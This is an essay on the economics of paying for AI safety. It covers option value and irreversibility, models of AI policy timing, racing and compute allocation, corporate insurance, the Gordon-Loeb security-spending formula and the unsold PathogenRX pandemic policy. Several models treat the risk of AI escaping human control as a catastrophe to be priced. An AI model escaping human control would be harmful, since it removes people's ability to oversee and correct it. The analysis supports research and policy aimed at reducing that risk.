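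*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* also finds that the prospect of learning favours flexibility in more cases than economists generally recognise. The exception is people who are very unwilling to let their consumption vary over time. In standard models, these are the same people who have a high risk-aversion coefficient, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to.

The argument from irreversible harm is the easier one for an advocate of AI safety to make. It works even for a board that cares only about average gains, so the advocate does not have to estimate how prudent the board is. But it depends on the board learning something useful before it is too late to act.

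### Will the evidence arrive in time?

In the original example, the board was sure to discover the size of the risk within a year. Suppose instead that the accident might happen first, in which case the programme is useless. If q is the chance that a large risk reveals itself in time, waiting is worth

q × 0.4 × (300 − 100) = 80q million dollars.

Paying now is worth $20 million, so the board should wait if the chance of a timely warning is above 25%. That favours the sceptics, since many boards would expect the chance to be at least that high.

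But the programme in this example is barely worth its cost. If it instead saved $1 billion when the risk is large, paying now would be worth $300 million and waiting would be worth $360 million multiplied by q, the chance of a timely warning. The board should then wait only if q is above 83%. The more a programme is worth today, the surer the board has to be of a timely warning before it delays.

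The warning may also be unreliable. Suppose a test detects a large risk 80% of the time but gives a false alarm 20% of the time when the risk is small. A board that pays only after an alarm will sometimes miss a real danger and sometimes waste its money. If the programme will work just as well after the delay, waiting for this test is worth $52 million, compared with $80 million for a test that is always right. If the delay halves the programme's benefit, waiting for the imperfect test is worth only $4 million. Whether an imperfect test is a good reason to delay can therefore depend on how much of the benefit would be lost by waiting.

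Someone also has to produce the evidence. Arrow and Fisher assumed that information about the consequences of development would arrive whether or not society went ahead. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call this "independent learning". The assumption fits a board that expects university researchers to publish a good study next year, but not one whose own systems need testing. If that company runs no tests, its board will know no more in a year than it knows today. Paying for the programme then will be worth $20 million at most, and less if the programme has become less effective.

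A board in that position should consider paying for research first. If $10 million of research would reveal the size of the risk, and therefore whether the board needs the programme, and the programme would work as well next year, this plan is worth $70 million. Preparation is worth the same, but its purpose is to make sure that the programme will still work if the board needs it. If the board needs both research and preparation, and each costs $10 million, the plan is worth $60 million, still three times as much as paying for the whole programme now.

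Gollier and Treich warn in *Precautionary principle* that people may exploit a lack of scientific evidence to promote their own interests. A company that profits from delay may have little reason to fund a study that could end the delay. Companies can also wait for one another to pay for research that would help them all, and if every company does this, they learn nothing from a year of waiting.

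A company can learn from small accidents if they resemble the large one it fears. If they don't, and the disaster itself would be the first clear sign of danger, q is zero and the option to wait is worthless.

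## How is the option argument used for and against early AI policy?

A government that delays an AI law can still pass it later, and one that hires AI experts now will be better able to write it. Economists would call each of these an option, so people who want governments to wait and people who want them to start spending can appeal to the same theory.

### The case for waiting

In *The Value of Waiting*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Rinehart (2025) argues that the widening gap between technology and the law, which worries many people, is often a reason to wait. He thinks a government that writes new rules for every invention will probably get some of them wrong. A regulator that waits can still use its authority once it knows more, and he wants governments to count the value of that flexibility when they judge a new rule.

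Rinehart thinks the public would still be protected while regulators wait. He points to more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents that bear on AI, along with discrimination cases, consumer protection law and the power to recall products. He admits that the regulator's option to act later creates legal uncertainty for companies. He thinks this explains why big technology companies often ask for federal laws, but that hasty state laws could leave them worse off than the uncertainty does.

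Critics reply that the risks are too high to wait. Rinehart answers that existing legal tools are strong, that speculative risks are a federal matter, and that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention".

He doesn't estimate how much harm a delay would do or how much governments would learn from it, and the value of waiting depends on both. Lawsuits and recalls also tend to come after someone has been hurt, which is too late for a disaster nobody survives. Detection also requires someone to test the models and tell the government what they find.

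### Paying to be able to act later

In *Radical Optionality*, written for the Institute for Law and AI, Winter and Bullock (2026) agree with Rinehart that detailed rules would be premature. But they don't think a government can count on being able to act later unless it prepares, so they want governments to pay for that ability now.

They assume that AI as important as the industrial revolution might arrive within ten years, and that nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to manage it. They also assume that a technology with such large military uses will need some government oversight, and that building the institutions to provide it takes years. They don't defend the first assumption, and someone who rejects it has little reason to accept the rest.

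They recommend that governments:

- require AI companies to report on their most advanced models, and later to undergo audits
- protect employees who warn officials about serious dangers
- test models and set security standards that make them harder to steal
- pay enough to recruit experts before an emergency
- write rules that regulators can update quickly.

The last recommendation responds to cases like California's vetoed bill SB 1047, which covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the legislature passed the bill, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

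Winter and Bullock think these measures would cost companies very little. They estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. But taxpayers would bear most of the cost of Winter and Bullock's programme. They say governments should spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on keeping their options open, and argue that even a 5% chance of a measure helping would justify its cost a thousand times over.

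Whether a small chance of helping justifies a measure's cost depends on how much the measure would help. Suppose it has a 5% chance of lowering the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction would be worth about $3.4 trillion to Americans, so a 5% chance of it is worth $170 billion. This would justify a very large programme, but the benefit would be a thousand times the cost only if the programme cost $170 million or less. The value of an option is also limited. When a year's delay would halve the benefit of the safety director's $100 million programme, preparation was worth at most $60 million.

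Winter and Bullock answer four objections. The first is that regulators with new powers will find reasons to use them. They reply that elected politicians should supervise the regulators, and that reporting rules and better hiring are hard to abuse. The second is that flexible rules bypass the public. They acknowledge a trade-off, but think an unprepared government is more likely to take drastic and undemocratic action in a crisis.

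The third objection is that a government might use its new capacity to entrench itself. They take this risk seriously enough to leave wider emergency powers out of their proposals. They also suggest that officials should use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. The last objection is that private organisations could regulate AI instead. They reply that the leading proposals for private regulation still need a competent public office to license and supervise the private regulators.

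The two essays disagree mainly about which step is hard to reverse. Rinehart worries about bad laws, and Winter and Bullock agree that regulations tend to stick. But they point out that Congress enacted only 27 laws in 2023, so it is risky to assume it could act quickly later. Slow legislatures are a reason both to avoid rigid laws now and to prepare early. Winter and Bullock also opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws because a slow Congress would have found it hard to undo. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

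### Learning by waiting and learning by using

Economic models of AI policy clarify the disagreement by specifying where new information comes from. In a 2024 model by Acemoglu and Lensman, society learns about a technology's risks as time passes and should adopt the technology gradually. In a 2025 model by Gans, people learn by adopting the technology, which generally favours faster adoption. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, contrasts the two results.

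A simple example shows why the source of information matters. Suppose a new AI system would bring $1 billion of benefits a year for ten years if it is safe. There is a 20% chance that it is unsafe, in which case using it everywhere would cause $10 billion of permanent damage. Using it everywhere today is worth

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = $6 billion.

If university researchers will discover within a year whether it is safe, waiting for them is worth 0.8 × 9 = $7.2 billion. But if people can learn only by using it, a year of waiting teaches them nothing and lowers the value to $5.2 billion. They should instead start with a trial. Using the system at a tenth of full scale for a year is worth

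0.8 × (0.1 + 9) − 0.2 × 1 = $7.08 billion,

provided that the trial reveals the danger and does only a tenth of the damage. If even a small trial could cause the whole $10 billion of damage, it would be worth only $5.28 billion, less than using the system everywhere at once. Trials are therefore a good way to learn about medical errors and a poor way to learn whether an AI would escape human control.

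In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine both kinds of learning. In their model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology that may be good or bad, and it can't scale back down. The company may know more than the regulator, and it cares too little about the harm or gains too much from success. The regulator doesn't know how the company learns or exactly what it wants, so it looks for the policy with the best worst-case result.

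The best policy is an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the regulator caps the technology at the level it would choose itself given what it knows, and moves the cap as it learns more. A company that goes more slowly than the cap allows may be keeping its options open in case bad news arrives, and Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator never loses from this restraint. For a technology with a finite number of levels, they also prove that among the policies with the best worst-case result, this is the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. An earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), reaches a similar result with a fixed tax and a limit that tightens or loosens as the regulator's beliefs change.

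These results still depend on a forecast. The regulator doesn't need to know what the company knows, but its cap depends on how likely it thinks the technology is to be dangerous. In the example, the one-year trial is better than immediate full use only if the chance of danger is above about 9%. Koh and Sanguanmoo also model a single company, so they don't consider how a rival in another country would affect their speed limit.

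### How long should a launch wait?

Bostrom, who compared superintelligence to risky surgery, asks how long people should wait for the operation to become safer. In his basic timing model, people die at a rate of 2.5% a year before launch and about 0.07% a year after a successful one. The launch might also kill everyone, but safety work steadily lowers that risk. To maximise the life expectancy of people alive today, society should launch when the remaining risk has fallen to

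(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where m₀ and m₁ are the death rates before and after launch, and r is the rate at which safety work lowers the risk. The formula gives these delays, in years:

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
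| 80% | 14.3 | 13.8 | 4.6 | 1.9 |

Long delays make sense only when the risk is high and safety improves at a moderate pace. If progress is very slow, waiting usually achieves too little, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough. How long to wait also depends heavily on the risk forecast. If the risk falls by 10% a year, someone who puts it at 20% should wait eight months, and someone who puts it at 50% should wait more than nine years.

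The model doesn't include a safety budget, but it shows why both of these people might want one. Suppose the risk is 50% today, and extra research makes it fall by 50% a year instead of 10%. Society should then launch after 3.9 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch is 3.4% instead of 19%.

Bostrom assumes in his later models that safety work goes fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence, because researchers can then study that system directly. The best policy in these models is often to develop AI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before fully deploying it. In some scenarios, speeding up development is worthwhile because this period then comes sooner.

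He also considers a society that doesn't know the risk but can run tests. It starts by giving equal weight to seven possible risk levels between 1% and 99%. Each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, the society runs a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to the remaining risk. The best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, so the launch date can't be fixed in advance. The tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

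Poorly designed pauses could backfire. If a government pauses too early and the pause seems to achieve nothing, people may refuse to pause again when it matters. A pause that exempts the military could push AI research into secret programmes. Computing power could also accumulate during a pause and make progress more sudden afterwards. Bostrom is less worried about a leading company that pauses to work on safety, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up.

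Bostrom has told critics that his focus on people alive today may be one part of a more plausible view, and that he wouldn't necessarily endorse it on its own. He also advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

### When a rival won't wait

An option to wait is worth little if a competitor can take the prize first. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work. Each can lead or follow. If the leader's system is safe, the leader wins a prize V, of which the follower may get a share S. If it is unsafe, both players lose D. Their expected payoffs are

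leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D,

where π is the chance that the system is safe and I is the cost of deploying it.

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following, however large D is. The player prefers to lead whenever V is above I / ((1 − 2S)π).

Suppose deployment costs $100 billion, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, a catastrophe would cost each player $1 trillion, and the winner takes everything. A player prefers leading to following if the prize is worth more than $125 billion, but expects to gain from leading only if it is worth more than $375 billion. Tan calls the range between these the "suicide region". If the prize is worth $200 billion, the leader expects to lose $140 billion and the follower $200 billion, so both rush to lead. If a catastrophe would cost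 each player $10 trillion instead, the lower limit would stay at $125 billion and the upper limit would rise to more than $2.6 trillion.

Players who think they are more careful than their rivals have even more reason to hurry. If a player believes its own system is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 70%, leading seems to save it $100 billion in expected damage, which is enough to cover the whole cost of deployment.

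Tan's result depends on the assumption that if one player holds back, the other deploys immediately, with the same chance of disaster. In the example, both players would be better off if neither deployed, but Tan compares only leading with following. Tan describes a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which players choose whether to cooperate before a race starts. In that model, mutual restraint can last if the harm from misaligned AI outweighs the advantage of being first. Tan also leaves it to future research to calculate what the option to wait is worth, so the paper is better evidence about the pressure to race than about that value.

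The suicide region disappears if the law makes a player liable for enough of the damage, or if the winner has to share enough of the prize. In the example, giving the follower a 40% share would eliminate it. Safety research can also shrink the region. If it raised the chance of a safe system from 80% to 90%, the region would cover a $111 billion range of prizes instead of a $250 billion range. A safety budget can therefore reduce the danger even when nobody is willing to slow down, as long as the research keeps up with the race.

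### Pacing when safety research may not work

A government that can slow AI down still needs to know what the extra time would achieve. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, also by Gan, models a company that divides its computing power between customers, safety research and capability research, which makes its AI more powerful. The government wants to limit the monthly risk of losing control of AI, but it can't let the company fall more than 12 months behind schedule, because a foreign rival might overtake the company. The government has to write the rules before it knows how productive safety research is.

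The numbers come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, the company takes 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything, and the chance of catastrophe over that period is 75%. Without any safety knowledge, the last model would carry about 57 times the monthly risk that the government allows, so safety research would have to halve the risk nearly six times to meet the limit. This research would take 17.2 months even with all the company's computing power, and the government can allow 30 months in total. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, the government can't keep both promises under any rule.

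In one strategy, the company spends a year on safety research alone and then follows its original development path a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so it needs only an eighth of the total for capability research instead of half. The strategy works if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed level, and at 69% it lowers the chance of catastrophe to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years, including all the value from the first two years.

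The government could instead set rules for how the company uses its computing power and accept whatever risk remains. The paper compares such rules under ten sets of assumptions about how safety research works. The table gives the change in the chance of catastrophe, in percentage points.

| Rule | Best result | Worst result |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares of computing power for safety research and customers | −71 | −15 |
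| A pause in capability research, with the freed computing power used for safety | −68 | −21 |
| A ban on using the newest models for AI research | −36 | +12 |
| A ceiling on monthly risk | −74 | +24 |

The first two rules reduce risk in all ten versions because they move computing power into safety research early. A ceiling on risk may lead the company to spend longer operating dangerous models, because the company meets the ceiling by slowing down. The ceiling also makes the delay unpredictable. A company that needed 12 extra months at the assumed research productivity would need 25 if research were half as productive.

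If safety research achieves nothing, even the minimum shares raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 points, because development takes longer and each model has more time to cause a disaster. A government can choose one of the first two rules without knowing exactly how well safety research works, but it needs to believe the research works to some extent.

### Does any model support a fixed budget?

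The models lead to different conclusions partly because they make different assumptions about what is gained and lost by waiting. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, waiting gives up some benefits but brings information. In Bostrom's, waiting also means more people die before the launch. In Tan's, a player who waits loses the prize without escaping the catastrophe. None of these models shows that a government should choose a safety budget without first judging how likely AI is to be dangerous.

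Gan's paper on safety compute, the computing power a company uses for safety research, comes closest. It starts with a company that gives half its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and the rest to customers. The government lets customers lose up to 11.5% of the value they would otherwise receive during the dangerous period, or about two months' worth. If customers give up enough computing power to raise the safety share to almost 15% throughout, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. If the company does more of the safety research early, it falls to 51% for the same loss of service. With a starting chance of 25% instead of 75%, early research lowers it to 14%.

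The money for safety can come from slowing capability research instead of from customers. Capability research is the cheaper source when it uses more than about 64% of a company's computing power. In the first half of 2026, at least 73% of Anthropic's spending on computing power went to something other than paying customers, though this includes spending on free users.

Gan then considers a government that has to fix the shares before it knows how safety research works. He models 13 possibilities and chooses the rule by minimax regret. In the ten where safety research doesn't make AI more capable, the fixed rule keeps the chance of catastrophe within 0.15 percentage points of what a fully informed government could achieve with the same kind of rule. Knowing how productive the research is would hardly change how the government divides the computing power.

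This result supports committing to a division of computing power under uncertainty, but not to a particular budget. The government in the model starts with a limit on what customers can lose and lowers the risk as far as that limit allows. It has no reason to save money when safety research turns out to be weak, so learning this should change little. If customers lost three times as much, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 36%, and if they lost six times as much, to 30%. The model provides no basis for choosing between these budgets. A small regret also doesn't mean that people are safe, since the fixed rule leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe if the danger continues after the company finishes developing its AI.

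In the other three possibilities, safety research also makes AI more capable, and ignorance leads to greater regret. When customers can immediately use the computing power that capability research frees at the end, the fixed rule's largest regret is 5.9 percentage points. Finding out whether safety research has this side effect would remove that regret, but finding out whether the research is weak would not reduce it. A funder who can study only one of these questions should therefore study whether its safety projects also make AI more capable.

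## Do firms pay for protection against rare losses they cannot measure?

The safety director's board answers to shareholders, and most shareholders in a large company own shares in many others. If one company's warehouse burns down, a fund that holds shares in 500 companies loses very little. This makes it puzzling that companies buy insurance. A company with a 1% chance of a $100 million fire has an expected loss of $1 million, but an insurer might charge $1.3 million to cover its own costs too. The company would be paying an extra $300,000 to remove a risk that its investors have already spread across their other shares.

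Companies buy a lot of insurance. Commercial policies made up 45.8% of net premiums in 2013, according to Seigfreid's *Synopsis Mayers and Smith*, which summarizes a 1982 article by the economists David Mayers and Clifford Smith. Mayers and Smith argued that companies have reasons to insure that are unrelated to fear of risk.

### Why a company would hedge

One reason to insure is the cost of going bankrupt. If the fire would bankrupt the company, lawyers and advisers might cost another $40 million. A 1% chance of that is an expected cost of $400,000, more than the extra $300,000 in the premium, so the company should insure. But Mayers and Smith thought bankruptcy costs were fairly small, and because these costs grow more slowly than the company does, they are a weaker reason for a giant company to insure than for a small one.

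Taxes give companies another reason to insure. A company can usually deduct a loss from its taxable profits, but after a loss bigger than several years' earnings, it may not have enough profit to use the whole deduction. Insurers also handle claims more cheaply than most companies can, and they monitor managers who might otherwise put off safety spending until after they retire.

Froot, Scharfstein and Stein (1993), in *Risk Management*, add a reason that matters more to a fast-growing company. Raising money from outsiders usually costs a company more than using its own cash, so a loss can force it to give up good investments. Suppose the company has $100 million in cash and plans to spend it on a data centre worth $150 million. If the fire uses up the cash and outside money would cost an extra $60 million, the company will cancel the data centre. The fire then costs it $150 million instead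 of $100 million. A 1% chance of losing the extra $50 million is an expected loss of $500,000, which again justifies the insurance.

A safety director could use this argument without mentioning anyone's fear of risk, by telling her board that an accident would leave the company unable to pay for its next model. But protection also uses up cash, so a company that is short of money has the least to spend on preventing an accident, even though it has the most to lose from one.

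Companies hedge some risks heavily. Froot, Scharfstein and Stein's *A Framework for Risk Management* cites a US government estimate that the use of derivatives, contracts that can protect a buyer against price changes, grew by 145% between 1989 and 1992. But companies mostly use derivatives to hedge against changes in things like exchange rates and energy prices, which markets measure every day.

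### When the loss is bigger than the company

Shareholders can refuse protection that is clearly worth its price. Take a company worth $100 million that owes its lenders $60 million. It has a 10% chance of an accident costing $80 million, and for $5 million it can prevent the accident. These are the expected values, in millions of dollars:

| | Shareholders | Lenders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without prevention | 36 | 56 | 92 |
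| With prevention | 35 | 60 | 95 |

Prevention costs $5 million and saves an expected $8 million, but the shareholders pay all of the cost and half of the saving goes to the lenders, who would otherwise bear half of the loss. The shareholders are therefore $1 million better off without prevention. Mayers and Smith identified this problem in a 1987 article. *Corporate Insurance with Safety Loadings* (2023) corrects an earlier claim that companies with risky debt buy insurance only when they owe a lot. In its model, they generally buy insurance when their risky debt is low, and whether heavily indebted companies also buy it depends on how much the insurer charges above the expected loss.

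Lenders can anticipate this, and Seigfreid notes that their loan agreements often require the company to keep certain insurance. People who might be hurt by an accident usually have no contract with the company, so they can't set conditions in advance.

The same problem appears without any debt if the accident would cost more than the company is worth. The safety director's programme would cut the chance of a $20 billion accident by one percentage point, which is worth $200 million. But if the company is worth only $8 billion, its shareholders can't lose more than that, so the programme is worth only $80 million to them. They should turn down her request for $100 million even if they believe her numbers. *Optimal Insurance Policy Indemnity Schedules* (Huberman, Mayers and Smith, 1983) uses this limit on owners' losses to explain why insurance policies have a maximum payout. A company has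 little reason to pay for cover against losses that bankruptcy would leave to someone else.

Telling a board that the worst case is ruinous is therefore a weaker argument than it seems. It is stronger when the company is worth hundreds of billions of dollars and could pay for most accidents, or when its managers care about more than the share price.

### How managers think about risk

Managers often pay for protection against rare losses they can't measure. They can't spread their careers across many companies, and they don't treat risk the way finance textbooks recommend. *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (March and Shapira, 1987) reviewed studies of how executives make risky decisions and found that executives were "quite insensitive" to estimates of probability. They cared more about whether a decision threatened an important performance target. They also distinguished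 sharply between gambling and taking risks, which they saw as part of the job.

Shapira's *Risk Taking* reports a later survey of 700 managers, who tended to imagine scenarios instead of estimating probabilities and cared a great deal about staying in control and avoiding especially dangerous outcomes. British managers in a large postal survey also paid more attention to how bad an outcome could be than to how likely it was.

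This looks encouraging for the hedge argument. A board that doesn't use probabilities won't object to an argument without them, and a vivid account of an accident may persuade it more than a forecast of 10%. But people who ignore probabilities can also ignore a danger altogether, particularly if nothing like it has happened to them. Performance targets also discourage safety spending, because this year's results include the cost of a safety programme but don't show the accidents it prevents.

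### A formula for security spending

Computer security has a well-known model of how much a company should spend on protection. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, consider a company with one set of data to protect, such as a list of customers. The chance of an attack is t, and a successful attack would cost λ. They multiply these to get L. If the company spends nothing extra, an attack succeeds with probability v, so the expected loss is vL. Spending z lowers the chance of success to S(z, v), and the company chooses z to maximise

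[v − S(z, v)] · L − z.

The firm should keep spending until the last dollar prevents one dollar of expected loss. Gordon and Loeb calculated the best amount for two families of the function S, and in both it was at most 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss.

The second family shows where the 37% comes from. In it, each extra dollar removes the same proportion of whatever risk remains. If the first dollar prevents x dollars of expected loss, the best share of the expected loss to spend is

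ln(x) / x.

When the first dollar prevents $1 or less, the company should spend nothing. When it prevents $1.50, the best share is 27%. The best share peaks at 37% when the first dollar prevents $2.72, then falls to 23% at $10 and under 5% at $100, because very effective protection solves most of the problem cheaply. Better safety research could lower the best budget in Jones's model in much the same way.

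The ceiling doesn't always hold. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, found a function that meets all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions and justifies spending up to 50% of the expected loss. If one technical condition is relaxed, the best amount to spend can come close to 100%. This happens when a company can remove a threat almost completely and each dollar works nearly as well as the one before, so it is worth spending until the threat is nearly gone. Willemson points out that there is no reason to think any of these functions describes a real threat.

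Even if the 37% were reliable, a company would have to know its expected loss to use it. Suppose an attack is certain and a successful one would cost $400,000. In one of Gordon and Loeb's examples, the best budget depends on the chance of success like this:

| Chance that the attack succeeds | Expected loss | Best spending |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $100,000 | $0 |
| 50% | $200,000 | $41,000 |
| 100% | $400,000 | $100,000 |

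A company that can't tell whether the chance is 25% or 50% doesn't know whether to spend anything. If the second family is correct, the same company should buy extra security only when the chance is between about 10% and 70%. Above that range, the data are so exposed that they cost too much to protect.

The safety director has the same problem with her $20 billion accident. If its chance is 30%, the expected loss is $6 billion and the spending ceiling is about $2.2 billion, far above the $100 million she wants. If its chance is 1%, the ceiling is about $74 million and her request is too high. The formula still requires an estimate of the probability, which the hedge argument is meant to avoid.

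Gordon and Loeb's model assumes that a company cares only about its average loss. They consider this unrealistic when a loss would be catastrophic, and they didn't intend the model for such cases. They add that a risk-averse company would spend more. That isn't always true of security that makes a breach less likely, as Dionne and Eeckhoudt's work on self-protection showed. The model also treats the threat as constant. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) extends it to attacks that come in bursts.

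### Spending because someone insists

Gordon and Loeb cite a survey by the Computer Security Institute in which 91% of respondents had detected a breach in the previous year. Those that put a figure on their losses reported an average of more than $2 million. Gordon and Loeb thought many companies were probably spending too little. They may be right, but breaches alone don't prove it. In the example with a 50% chance that an attack succeeds, a company that spends the ideal $41,000 still has a 35% chance of losing the data.

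According to Willemson, companies mostly choose their defences by rules of thumb and experience. A case from outside computing suggests that a good estimate of the risk wouldn't necessarily change that. Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros (1993), in *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure*, describe the owners of America's 1.5 million regulated underground tanks of petrol and chemicals. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that at least a quarter of the tanks were leaking. A test cost about $1,000, and a clean-up cost from $7,500 for a small leak to more than $1 million for a serious one. With a one-in-four chance of a leak, a test was worth its price if finding a leak early saved $4,000. Yet many owners, especially small businesses, were reluctant to pay for one.

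The owners may have been acting sensibly. Someone whose petrol station was worth $200,000 couldn't pay a $1 million bill, so they had little reason to look for a leak that might bring one. The federal government responded by requiring leak detection on new tanks and making owners either protect old tanks from corrosion or remove them. Owners also had to show that they could pay for up to $1 million of damage. Few insurers would cover them, so states set up funds that charged about a tenth of what a commercial insurer would have.

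### How insurers price the unknown

Insurers were wary of the tanks partly because they didn't know how likely a leak was or what it would cost. Kunreuther and colleagues brought together three surveys that measured how much this kind of ignorance adds to the price of insurance.

In the first, 463 actuaries, the specialists who calculate premiums, priced imaginary risks. One was a warranty on 100,000 computers, each with a part that would cost $100 to repair. When the actuaries knew that the chance of failure was 1%, and that either all the parts would fail or none would, the median price was $1.22 per computer, close to the expected cost of $1. When the 1% was only a best guess, the median price was about $11, which would be the expected cost if the chance of failure were 11%.

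Doubt about the probability raised the price more for rarer failures. It doubled the price when the best guess was 10%, but multiplied it by nine at 1% and by ten at 0.1%. These increases were for parts that would all fail together. When failures were independent, doubt about a 1% chance raised the price only from $1.05 to $2. Each figure comes from just 14 to 22 actuaries, so the exact multiples are unreliable.

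The second survey asked underwriters, who decide whether to offer a policy and at what price, about a 1% chance of losing $1 million. The expected loss was $10,000 in every case. Sometimes the experts disagreed about the probability, and sometimes the loss could be anything from zero to $2 million. The average answers imply these premiums:

| | Everything known | Disputed probability | Uncertain loss | Both |
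|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed risk | $15,900 | $24,400 | $17,900 | $27,000 |
| Earthquake | $19,600 | $23,300 | $23,800 | $29,400 |
| Leaking tank | $17,500 | $27,000 | $24,400 | $32,300 |

The price of tank insurance was 84% higher when neither the probability nor the size of the loss was known, although the expected loss was the same. A third survey, of reinsurers (companies that insure other insurers), found a similar pattern, but only 9% of those invited gave usable answers. All three surveys asked about imaginary policies, and competition might push real prices down.

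Kunreuther and colleagues suggest several reasons for the higher prices. An underwriter whose company goes bankrupt may never work at that level again, and people are more cautious about unknown odds when they expect others to judge their decisions. Insurers may also add a margin for the same uncertainty more than once. One actuary multiplied his price by 1.25 as a "conf factor" when the probability was uncertain. An underwriter who doesn't know about that adjustment may add another, and the reinsurer may add a third.

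In interviews, reinsurers indicated that they would probably offer cover at a higher price if experts disagreed about the probability or the risk was unfamiliar. They tended to refuse at any price if they suspected they hadn't been told something important, or if they couldn't judge how good the information was. By that standard, public disagreement about AI risk is less of an obstacle to getting cover than a company keeping its test results to itself.

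These professionals behave roughly as the hedge argument recommends, taking a danger more seriously when they are uncertain about it. But they sell protection, so their caution raises its price, and a market needs buyers who are just as worried.

### The pandemic policy that nobody bought

In May 2018, the insurance broker Marsh began selling PathogenRX, a policy that would pay companies for business they lost in an epidemic. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, underwrote it, and a company called Metabiota modelled the outbreaks. The policy filled a gap in ordinary business-interruption insurance, which generally pays only after physical damage such as a fire. After SARS, swine flu and Ebola, most insurers had also added clauses that excluded disease.

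PathogenRX was a parametric policy, which paid an agreed sum once an outbreak passed a set threshold, so there was no need to settle the size of the loss. Metabiota had built a database of past epidemics to help price it, and an index that scored from 0 to 100 how much each disease would frighten the public. Fear was relevant because frightened people avoid hotels even when they are not in danger.

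Marsh aimed the policy at airlines, hotels, casinos and sports teams. Insurance Journal's *This Insurance Would Have Helped in Coronavirus Crisis But Nobody Bought It* (2020) reports that no company bought it before Covid-19. Few companies bought anything similar. Gunther Kraut, Munich Re's head of epidemic risk, knew of one American healthcare company that had bought some pandemic protection, but the insurer later stopped offering it because of low demand. The Wimbledon tennis tournament was an exception. It asked for a pandemic clause after SARS in 2003 and was due to collect about $140 million in 2020. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, says that most businesses had no cover for interruptions caused by disease.

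Jaclyn Guerrero of Metabiota, one of the sellers, showed a large hospitality company that a severe epidemic lasting several months could cut its annual profit by $300 million to $800 million. This convinced the company's chief risk officer, but the company still said no. Clients often told her that nothing like this had happened for a hundred years. Others said they would think about it in next year's budget. The premium could run to millions of dollars, and no finance chief wanted to be the first in the industry to pay it.

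Marsh's chief executive, Doyle (2020), gave Congress a similar explanation in *Insuring against a Pandemic*. He said companies rarely bought pandemic insurance because it was expensive and a pandemic seemed unlikely, and they were reluctant to insure against something that "seems theoretical". A colleague quoted in Twin Cities Business' *Is Pandemic Insurance the Answer?* said nobody thought the risk justified the premium. Marsh had reasons to blame its customers, since it had designed the product and was asking Congress to support a new insurance scheme, but Guerrero remembered customers giving much the same reasons themselves.

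In a survey of chief executives for a 2010 panel at Davos, 60% said the threat of a global outbreak was real, but only 20% had an emergency plan. Many executives who believed in the threat evidently had no plan for it, so disbelief doesn't seem to have been the main reason firms lacked plans.

The usual reason for a company not to insure, that its investors can spread the risk across many companies, was also weaker for pandemics. A warehouse fire hits one company, but a pandemic hits nearly all of them at once. Insurers can't spread that risk either, which is why the cover was expensive and scarce. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry body, argues that private insurers could never have covered it on a large scale. *Examining Frameworks to Address Future Pandemic Risk* (South, 2021) put American insurers' spare capital at about $910 billion, most of it already committed to other risks,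 whereas Covid-19 would cost trillions. If PathogenRX had sold widely, Munich Re would have collected premiums for about 19 months and then had to pay every customer.

Companies sought pandemic cover when the virus appeared. By January 2020 they were asking Kraut for it, but he decided not to sell cover for the new disease. As late as November 2019, a company could have bought a policy that included it. Afterwards many insurers excluded pandemics more broadly, and South reported that some organisers were paying two or three times as much to insure their events against cancellation. Companies learn from a first disaster to buy protection against a second, but this doesn't help them if they can't survive the first.

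The case is an imperfect test of the hedge argument. PathogenRX was market insurance and would not have prevented any infections, so a board might reject it and still pay for research that makes a disaster less likely. And no one tried selling the same policy both with and without a forecast. The episode does show that a detailed loss estimate from a credible source wasn't enough to sell the policy to companies that hadn't seen such a loss for generations.

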